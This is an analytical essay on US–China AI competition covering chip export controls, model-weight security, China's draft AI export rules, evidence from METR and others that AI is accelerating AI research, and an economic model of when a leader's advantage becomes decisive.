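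The threshold for "significant" is low. The rule sets it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers any remote site large enough to train one. But it exempts systems that online shops and social media companies use. Chips used to recommend videos could also train language models, so officials will have to check what the exempt systems are used for.

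Smugglers have also moved many chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders can observe so little of the smuggling. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), American investigators began looking in 2024 at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

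American officials have not always wanted to enforce the controls. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that four agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Commercial interests also conflict, much as they did when British manufacturers argued over whether to export spinning machines. Nvidia profits from exports, while American AI developers gain if their competitors have fewer chips.

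### What the chip controls have achieved

The Cairo Review's essay argues that the controls have failed, citing the strong models that DeepSeek produced despite them in late 2024 and early 2025. It puts the cost to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and notes that China retaliated by restricting rare earths and other minerals. It also warns that China might take action against Taiwan if it believed that American companies, using chips made there, were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can.

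DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against export controls on chips than it looks. In 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much compute as it wanted. Anthropic has an interest in the controls, but Liang had no obvious reason to exaggerate their effect.

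The formula for a follower's lag gives a rough estimate of how much chip controls delay a rival. If China had twice as many chips, America's advantage in compute would fall from 7 to 1 to 3.5 to 1, and the calculated lag would fall from ten months to six and a half. Controls that halved China's compute would therefore have delayed its best models by less than four months, but they would also have halved the number of copies it could run. Chip controls are thus a poor way to deny a rival a particular capability, but a much better way to limit how widely the rival can use it.

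They may lose even that effect if they push China to build a large chip industry sooner than it otherwise would have. Nobody can measure this yet, because China wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and would have subsidised one anyway.

### Model weights

The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal a model and sets out five levels of security. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

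| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND judged that companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from national security agencies to do so. This level matters most in a contest between great powers, because a state that believed a model would give its rival a decisive advantage would make stealing it a top priority.

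Companies have made some progress since. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. A one-terabyte model that a fast line could transfer in about two hours would take 93 days at a million bits a second, which gives defenders far longer to notice the theft. But Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop a state that specifically targeted it.

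Two incidents in autumn 2026 tested other parts of the companies' defences. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). That month the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that no weights, source code or conversations were exposed and that Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

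Neither company reported losing weights, which is mildly reassuring. But neither case involved a known attempt by a state to take them, and a competent spy would copy the weights secretly. Meanwhile, the November rule abolished the only part of US export rules written specifically for weights, a control category created by the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Methods and the people who know them

The intruders at Anthropic got into internal messages, and the device at OpenAI was in a room where executives talk. A rival might learn methods from either source. Limiting outgoing data does not protect methods, because a useful training technique may take only a few sentences to explain.

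In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while building up an AI business in China. He pasted text from the files into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved the notes in another format, which required no hacking.

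Employees can also legally leave with whatever they remember. California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor. A company can sue over stolen documents, but it cannot easily stop former researchers from avoiding experiments they know have already failed there. Governments could restrict emigration or foreign employment, as Britain did with its artisans, but American laboratories employ many researchers from abroad and would lose some of their best people under such rules.

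Secrecy can still delay rivals by a few months, since they must rediscover what is kept from them. The delay is shorter for a competitor with strong researchers who are already working on the same problem.

### Published models and China's draft controls

A company that runs a model on its own computers can later change who is allowed to use it. According to Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions.

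No state or company can keep a model's capabilities from spreading once its weights are public. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week after the announcement someone posted them on the forum 4chan, The Verge reported. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not reach copies on private computers. A developer that publishes weights on purpose gives up the same control. It cannot fix flaws in other people's copies or see how people use them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can only keep its next model private, so the released model matters less as newer ones overtake it, except where it is already good enough to do harm.

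China, home to most of the leading open-weight developers, has begun moving to control such exports. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list, prohibiting exports of 14 and restricting exports of 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. It could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, which include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max.

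But the draft has wide exceptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that it covers running restricted models abroad but not giving foreigners access to them over the internet. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and developers who publish their models would get licences almost automatically, according to 凤凰网's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a Chinese explainer of the supposed "AI ban". The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered under the new policy and gone ahead with open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared.

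China is therefore claiming the power to stop exports but has not yet used it much. Its companies win foreign users by publishing models, and its government would lose influence if they stopped. China could use the power more if a Chinese model took the lead, because it would then have more to lose from giving the model away. America and China both control exports now, but each most tightly controls what it loses least by withholding. America restricts chips and has no special export rule for weights, while China proposes to restrict some models and refuses many of the chips America would sell it.

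### Is AI harder to contain than uranium?

Inspectors can check a country's nuclear material by weighing and measuring it, so a theft leaves a gap in the accounts. Detectors at a border may also pick up the material's radiation. Neither method works for a copied model file, because the original stays in place and the copy emits no radiation. The thief can then make as many more copies as there are chips to run them, whereas enough stolen enriched uranium for one bomb makes only one bomb.

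The usual reply is that chips are easier to control than uranium was. General Groves's attempt to corner uranium ore failed once Soviet prospectors searched seriously for deposits. Chips, however, have to be manufactured, and production of the leading ones depends on TSMC and ASML. Large data centres are also hard to hide because each needs as much electricity as a city.

This reply is sound for large quantities. China has spent years and enormous resources trying to replace foreign chips, and it still produces only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia. But chips are ordinary commercial goods that companies buy by the million, and unlike uranium, they can be used from another continent. A government can probably keep a rival from matching its total computing power for several years, but it has little hope of stopping the rival from getting the few hundred or few thousand chips needed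 to run a stolen or published model for spying, hacking or weapons research.

### Would automated research leave fewer people to leak?

Most leaks so far have come through people who stole information, changed jobs or talked carelessly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects leaks to become easier to prevent as AI becomes more powerful. If AI systems did nearly all of a company's research, he argues, hardly any humans would hold the important knowledge. A foreign intelligence service could not place a human spy in a team of AIs, and Kokotajlo thinks it would be much easier to stop AIs from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. A leader with better AI should also be better at keeping hackers out.

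The argument is plausible for spies and departing staff, but the number of people who know a secret has not been a good guide to how long it lasts. The thousands who worked at Bletchley Park kept their work secret for three decades. Only a few people at GCHQ knew about its public-key cryptography, but outsiders soon reinvented it.

Automation would also make the weights more valuable. Someone who steals a model today does not get the engineers who know how to improve it. In an automated laboratory, the model would do the engineers' work, so stealing it could transfer both the finished product and most of the skill used to build it. If thousands of researchers are copies of one model, a trick that gets one of them to reveal a secret will probably work on the others.

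Commercial pressure is a more serious problem for Kokotajlo's argument, since spies and hackers may account for only a small part of how AI methods spread. OpenAI taught rivals a great deal by selling its first reasoning models, and rivals can also learn from products through distillation. Automation doesn't prevent either kind of learning, and it may strengthen the temptation to sell, because an AI that can do research would be extremely valuable to drug companies, engineers and foreign governments.

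Kokotajlo accepts that the leader would sell abroad, but he expects it to keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best, which customers would still buy if nobody else had anything close. Developers already hold back some models for a few months. To do this for long, a company would need to be well ahead of all its competitors, or customers would go to a competitor that sold its best model. It would also need another way to pay for its chips. Anthropic and OpenAI are probably too closely matched for either to safely withhold its best model, as their separate discoveries in cryptography suggest.

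A government could remove that pressure by funding the research and forbidding sales. Rivals might still notice that the leading companies had stopped releasing models, as Flerov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing.

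## Does better AI speed up the making of still better AI?

An AI model can write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. If that help speeds up progress, and the improved models then help even more, the leader in AI has a source of growth that neither Britain's fleet nor America's bombs provided. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that supporters of a race rely partly on this idea, believing that once AI can greatly speed up AI research, AGI and a decisive strategic advantage are close.

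The feedback would be fastest if it did not require new chip factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a process in which AI systems take over all the research and improve network designs, training methods and data while the stock of chips stays fixed. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work.

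### When progress would accelerate and when it would fade

Eth and Davidson's argument depends on r, which measures the returns to research. Each time cumulative research effort (R) doubles, software efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute) doubles r times. Software efficiency therefore grows in proportion to Rʳ.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But to double efficiency again, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/r. Therefore

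time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

The table shows how long each doubling takes, in months, if the first takes six.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If r is 0.5, the AI keeps improving, but five doublings take more than 15 years, compared with 17 months if r is 2. Taken literally, the formula with r at 2 gives infinitely efficient software after about 20 months, so r would have to fall at some point as programs approached the limits of what the chips can do. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a chance of about 60 percent that such an explosion would squeeze more than three years of progress into less than one.

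Researchers often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. In that case r is 1.5 if research inputs double once a year, and 0.75 if they double twice. Eth and Davidson measured inputs by the number of human researchers and concluded that r was probably high enough for an intelligence explosion. Counting the growing supply of chips for experiments as an input would lower the estimate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the evidence suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models may be wrong.

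Some improvements also work much better in large models than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new network design saves about 10 percent of the compute in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Past measurements of progress include such gains because developers kept buying more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, the gains would be smaller.

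Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each model with one only slightly smaller. In another of his invented examples, a year's efficiency gain falls from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold when both sets of methods use the same compute. Since r depends on growth rates, that would reduce r by about a quarter. This would hardly matter if r were 2, but it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of exploding.

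### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the evaluation group METR. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

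METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

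METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The arithmetic is roughly

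1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

The 80 percent is the weakest part of this calculation. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI caused half of it, the result would be only 1.2. Outsiders cannot check METR's guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways anyway.

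The estimate surprised even people who expected rapid progress. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. The project's forecasters now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That forecast could easily change again, since a single report changed it so much.

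Employees' reports point in the same direction, though they are less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. METR had some doubts about whether the gains were this large. It had also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used to assess the risks of automated research, for its small sample and the framing of its questions, among other problems.

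Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Kwa (2026) calculated that this implied each researcher's output had more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagreed. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, which is doubtful if AI models write most of it.

### What the wider measurements add

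METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original data showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

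These results show that models can do longer and longer pieces of work, but not why the models improved. More chips, more staff and better training methods would also lengthen the horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Some of the acceleration probably came from that method, which human researchers developed.

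Models are weaker at work that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. If models can run experiments but cannot tell which are worth running, people will still limit the pace of research.

A third set of data concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text at the end of pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing among shrank by about 2 percent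 a year before February 2026 and about 14 percent a year afterward.

This does not mean that AI was improving seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. It adds that the sample of code was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve results from how OpenAI measured it.

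General capability indices show no matching break in the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the mismatch.

OpenAI's progress can also be explained without help from AI. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models successfully, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused compute all at once. An OpenAI executive had described its March model in similar terms. This explanation fits the sudden change in February better than growing AI assistance does, because the assistance should have built up gradually. METR's work at Anthropic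 is therefore the better evidence of feedback, even though OpenAI's curve is more dramatic.

Neither set of data shows whether r is above 1, because progress speeds up whenever AI takes over more of the research, whatever r is. In the table of doublings, the paths separate only after AI has taken over all the research.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

To test a new training method, researchers have to train a model with it, which uses chips. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips might have far more ideas than it could test.

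Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on labour and compute, and a company increases its research labour a thousandfold but keeps its compute fixed. The standard two-input formula gives these results.

| σ | Increase in research output | Extra labour needed for a 1.7-fold increase |
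|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 2 | About 270-fold | 2.6-fold |

If σ is 0.5, research can never go more than twice as fast without more chips, however many AI researchers the company runs. A 1.7-fold speed-up would then be close to the limit. If σ is 2, research could still become much faster. So the AI Futures Project's estimate is compatible with both an explosion and an acceleration that soon halts. The table also shows that researchers must become much more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7-fold, which is why Lifland and colleagues consider that speed-up more impressive than a 1.7-fold rise in employees' productivity.

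In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages. When they counted all the compute used for research, σ came out at about 2.6, which means labour could easily replace chips. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ came out at about zero, which means labour could hardly replace chips.

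The two results conflict because the largest models grew so quickly. Each researcher had much more compute than before, but each full-sized experiment also needed much more. The right estimate depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If most important improvements, like the design in Davidson's example, work well only in large models, the pessimistic estimate is closer to the truth. The data cover only four companies over about a decade, which is too little to settle the question.

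Forethought's main reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method trains a model of a given quality with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many such experiments. This is only partly convincing, because researchers who want to improve the best model usually need to experiment near its full size. AI systems doing research could also choose experiments better, find bugs before a run begins and stop failing runs early. This would help a great deal if people currently waste many experiments, but it requires the judgement that METR found models lacked.

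Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Since the largest runs of 2025 had probably exceeded that figure, Anthropic evidently made its models better by improving its methods. But the figure covers only the final training runs, so Anthropic may have used much more compute on the experiments that led to those methods.

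Training also takes time. gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs last three or four months. A company that trained one model after another on that schedule could produce only three or four generations a year, however quickly its AI researchers worked. It could shorten the runs as its methods improved, but each model would then be less capable than if it had been trained for the full time.

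METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. Outsiders therefore have no good way to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

### Lathes and computers

People have long used tools to make better tools. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut metal screws far more evenly than a person could by hand. A screw guided the lathe's cutting tool, so more accurate screws helped to make better lathes. In the twentieth century, engineers used computers to design chips that no one could have laid out on paper, and used the new chips to build faster computers.

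Computers had a high r. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, or about once every two years. Over roughly the same period, the research effort behind this progress grew about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, according to Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Dividing the doublings in transistors by the doublings in research effort gives an r of about 5. Yet chips improved at a fairly steady pace, rather than faster and faster, because the number of engineers grew more slowly than the number of transistors.

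If a tool does half of a project instantly, the project goes only twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. A lathe could not decide what to make, and design software could not invent a new kind of transistor. AI in 2026 still resembles these tools, since people choose the goals and most of the experiments. It would differ from them if it also took over the remaining work, because each improvement in AI would then provide more researchers or more skilled ones. No developer has reached that point, though in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

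### Public models and private ones

A country that sells its best lathes helps its customers make lathes too. In the same way, an AI developer that releases a model can speed up its competitors' research as well as its own. A 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic therefore does not mean the company was gaining on everyone else at that rate.

In the table's example, two developers start level, and without AI assistance each would triple its software efficiency in a year. The leader's best model speeds up its research 1.7-fold. In the second row, the follower uses an older model that speeds up its research 1.4-fold.

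| Model the follower uses | Follower's gain in a year | Leader's gain in a year | Leader's advantage after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's best model | 6.5-fold | 6.5-fold | None |
| An older model | 4.7-fold | 6.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| None | 3-fold | 6.5-fold | 2.2-fold |

The follower can get the older model without buying it from the leader. A Chinese developer can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, so the bottom row is unrealistic for any serious competitor. The top row is too simple, because a leader with more chips can run more copies of the same model on its research.

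The leader gains most from a model that it uses and nobody else has. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's published loss curve includes internal models from August, September and November 2026, none of which it had released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump in the spring followed by progress at the old rate, and that the continuing acceleration appears only when the internal models are included. Competitors who judge Anthropic by its products would therefore underestimate how advanced its models are and how fast they are improving.

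Both leading companies treat such information as valuable to rivals. Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), accepted that publishing the company's loss curve would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

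Keeping the model private does not protect the improvements it helps to find. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the weights. Even without a theft, the 1.4-fold advantage in the table amounts to less than three months of the follower's own progress. A follower that learned the leader's new methods within that time could cancel the gain from a year of faster research.

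## When would a lead grow faster than rivals can copy it?

The leader in AI can use its AI to advance faster while rivals copy what it has already done. Tobias Sytsma built a model for RAND to work out when the leader would pull away. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. He adapted the term from Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", but his version covers only income, not who could win a war.

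### Two gaps that feed each other

The model has two countries or blocs, a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, is how much more productive the leader's AI and other methods are. The deployment gap, z, is how much more labour the leader gains by putting AI to work. Both are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0 means that the two sides are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has a twofold advantage. Once the leader's head start has worn off, and as long as it has enough chips, the gaps change each year by

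change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z.

λx and λz are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. They are negative if the follower is catching up. With λx at −0.14, for example, a technology gap that nothing sustains halves in about five years. β is how much the leader's technology improves through use, since serving many users provides data and experience. ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

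If λx and λz are both negative, the gaps still grow when

βρ > λx × λz.

The left side of the condition is the strength of the loop between use and improvement, and the right side is how strongly the follower catches up. The table shows three cases, all with λz = −0.20.

| λx | β | ρ | βρ | λx × λz | Long-run change in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.028 | Halve every 10.6 years |
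| −0.14 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.028 | Double every 9 years |
| −0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.004 | Double every 28 years |

In the top row, the feedback is too weak to keep the leader ahead, but it doubles the time the follower needs to close half the gap, from about 5 years to 10.6. In the middle row, the lead grows, with the gap doubling every 9 years. Because the gap is measured in logarithms, doubling it squares the ratio of incomes, so a leader who starts with twice the follower's income has 4 times as much after 9 years and 16 times as much after 18.

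The bottom row has the same weak feedback as the top row, but its follower closes only about 2 percent of the technology gap a year and so falls further behind. A lead can therefore be self-reinforcing against one rival and temporary against another, as Britain's industrial lead was, even if the leader does nothing differently.

Under this condition, whether a lead grows or shrinks does not depend on its initial size. If the follower's catching up is stronger than the feedback, the leader will lose its lead whether it starts three months or two years ahead. If the feedback is stronger, the lead grows in both cases, and a longer head start only makes the gap large sooner.

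### When chips are scarce

A leader cannot deploy more AI than its chips can run. Sytsma therefore adds a hardware gap, h, which changes each year by

change in h = μ·y + λh·h.

Here y is the income gap and μ is how strongly a lead in income turns into extra chips, data centres and power supply. At first, a shortage of chips helps the follower, because the leader cannot spread its AI as fast as it would like. But a richer leader can also outspend the follower on hardware. The extra hardware lets it use more AI, the experience improves its technology, and its income rises again. If investment responds quickly, the gaps grow when

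βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

Sytsma lets μ range from 0.003 to 0.1, which he matches to extra investment of 0.3 to 10 percent of national output a year. The low end is close to what the world spent on cloud computing in late 2025, and the high end is comparable to a wartime mobilisation. The table shows the amount of learning from use that the loop needs when λx is −0.14 and λh is −0.20.

| μ | β must exceed |
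|---|---|
| 0.003 | 9.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 |

Sytsma never sets β above 1, so if rivals catch up at these rates, a leader that invests only as much as the world did in 2025 cannot start the loop, but one that mobilises on a wartime scale can start it with fairly modest learning.

This route matters because it does not require the leader to keep its methods secret. In a shorter article for RAND, Sytsma points out that DeepSeek's efficient models narrowed the gap in capability but not the one in infrastructure. The infrastructure gap is much wider. Private investors put $258.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by Futurism. The ratio is about 21 to 1, but it excludes government money, which is important in China.

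### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for advanced AI, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value at random from a wide range. The leader began with an advantage lasting 3 to 24 months, and each run covered 20 years.

In about 21 percent of the runs, the two sides converged. In about 51 percent, the leader ended with at least 100 times the follower's income. A leader starting from equality would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to build that lead in 20 years. The other 28 percent counted as diverging, but the leader's income after 20 years averaged only about 30 percent above the follower's, which few people would call decisive.

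The effect of a longer head start matched the algebra. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46 to 62 percent, while the share that converged stayed at about a fifth.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. When λx is positive, a technology gap widens by itself, even without learning from use. The median time to reach a 100-fold gap was about 10 years in these runs, though a few took only three, and about 14.5 years in the runs without a positive λx. Eighty of those slower runs depended on reinvestment in hardware. Only two depended on deployment alone, because a leader that deploys AI quickly usually runs short of chips.

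The 96 percent results mostly from the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of the draws were positive, and every positive value makes the lead grow. Separating the runs by whether they assumed self-improvement is more informative. The totals in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the width of the range.

| λx | Runs | Reached a 100-fold gap | Share |
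|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | About 2,500 | 1,942 | 78 percent |
| Negative | About 1,500 | 82 | 5 percent |

If we assume only a 10 percent chance of a positive λx and keep all of Sytsma's other ranges, a 100-fold gap appears in about 13 percent of cases instead of 51 percent. Sytsma presents the results as a map of possible outcomes, not a forecast, so neither figure is the probability that a country will achieve such a lead.

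The upper limit of 0.50 is also hard to defend. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader alone, that half of software progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. This gives

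0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53.

The quarter is a guess about how well rivals can copy, which is the question in dispute. Also, a leader that does research four times as fast as its follower adds a constant amount to the logarithmic gap each year, but a positive λx means that the gap grows faster as it gets larger. That requires each improvement to speed up the leader's research further relative to the follower's, which the evidence of faster research at Anthropic does not establish.

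### How fast is the copying?

The other end of Sytsma's range may underestimate how fast followers catch up. He based it on studies of how quickly the results of ordinary research and development become obsolete, where a standard assumption is 15 percent a year. But followers in AI have often matched a leading model within months.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a much higher rate. In this model, the follower does its own research and also closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. Gan chose that rate so that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

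A rate of 10.6 percent a month is equivalent to a λx of about −1.28 a year, more than four times the fastest catch-up that Sytsma considered. With that value in place of −0.14, the threshold for βρ rises from 0.028 to about 0.255. Feedback of β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 would then be too weak to widen the gaps, which would halve about every 5 years instead of doubling every 9 years. The comparison is rough because the two models measure capability differently, but it shows that whether the gaps grow or shrink depends heavily on the catch-up rate, which nobody knows well.

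A follower that copies rapidly may still not overtake the leader. In Gan's example, about 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from copying. As it approaches a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy and slows down, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because it could do more of the research itself.

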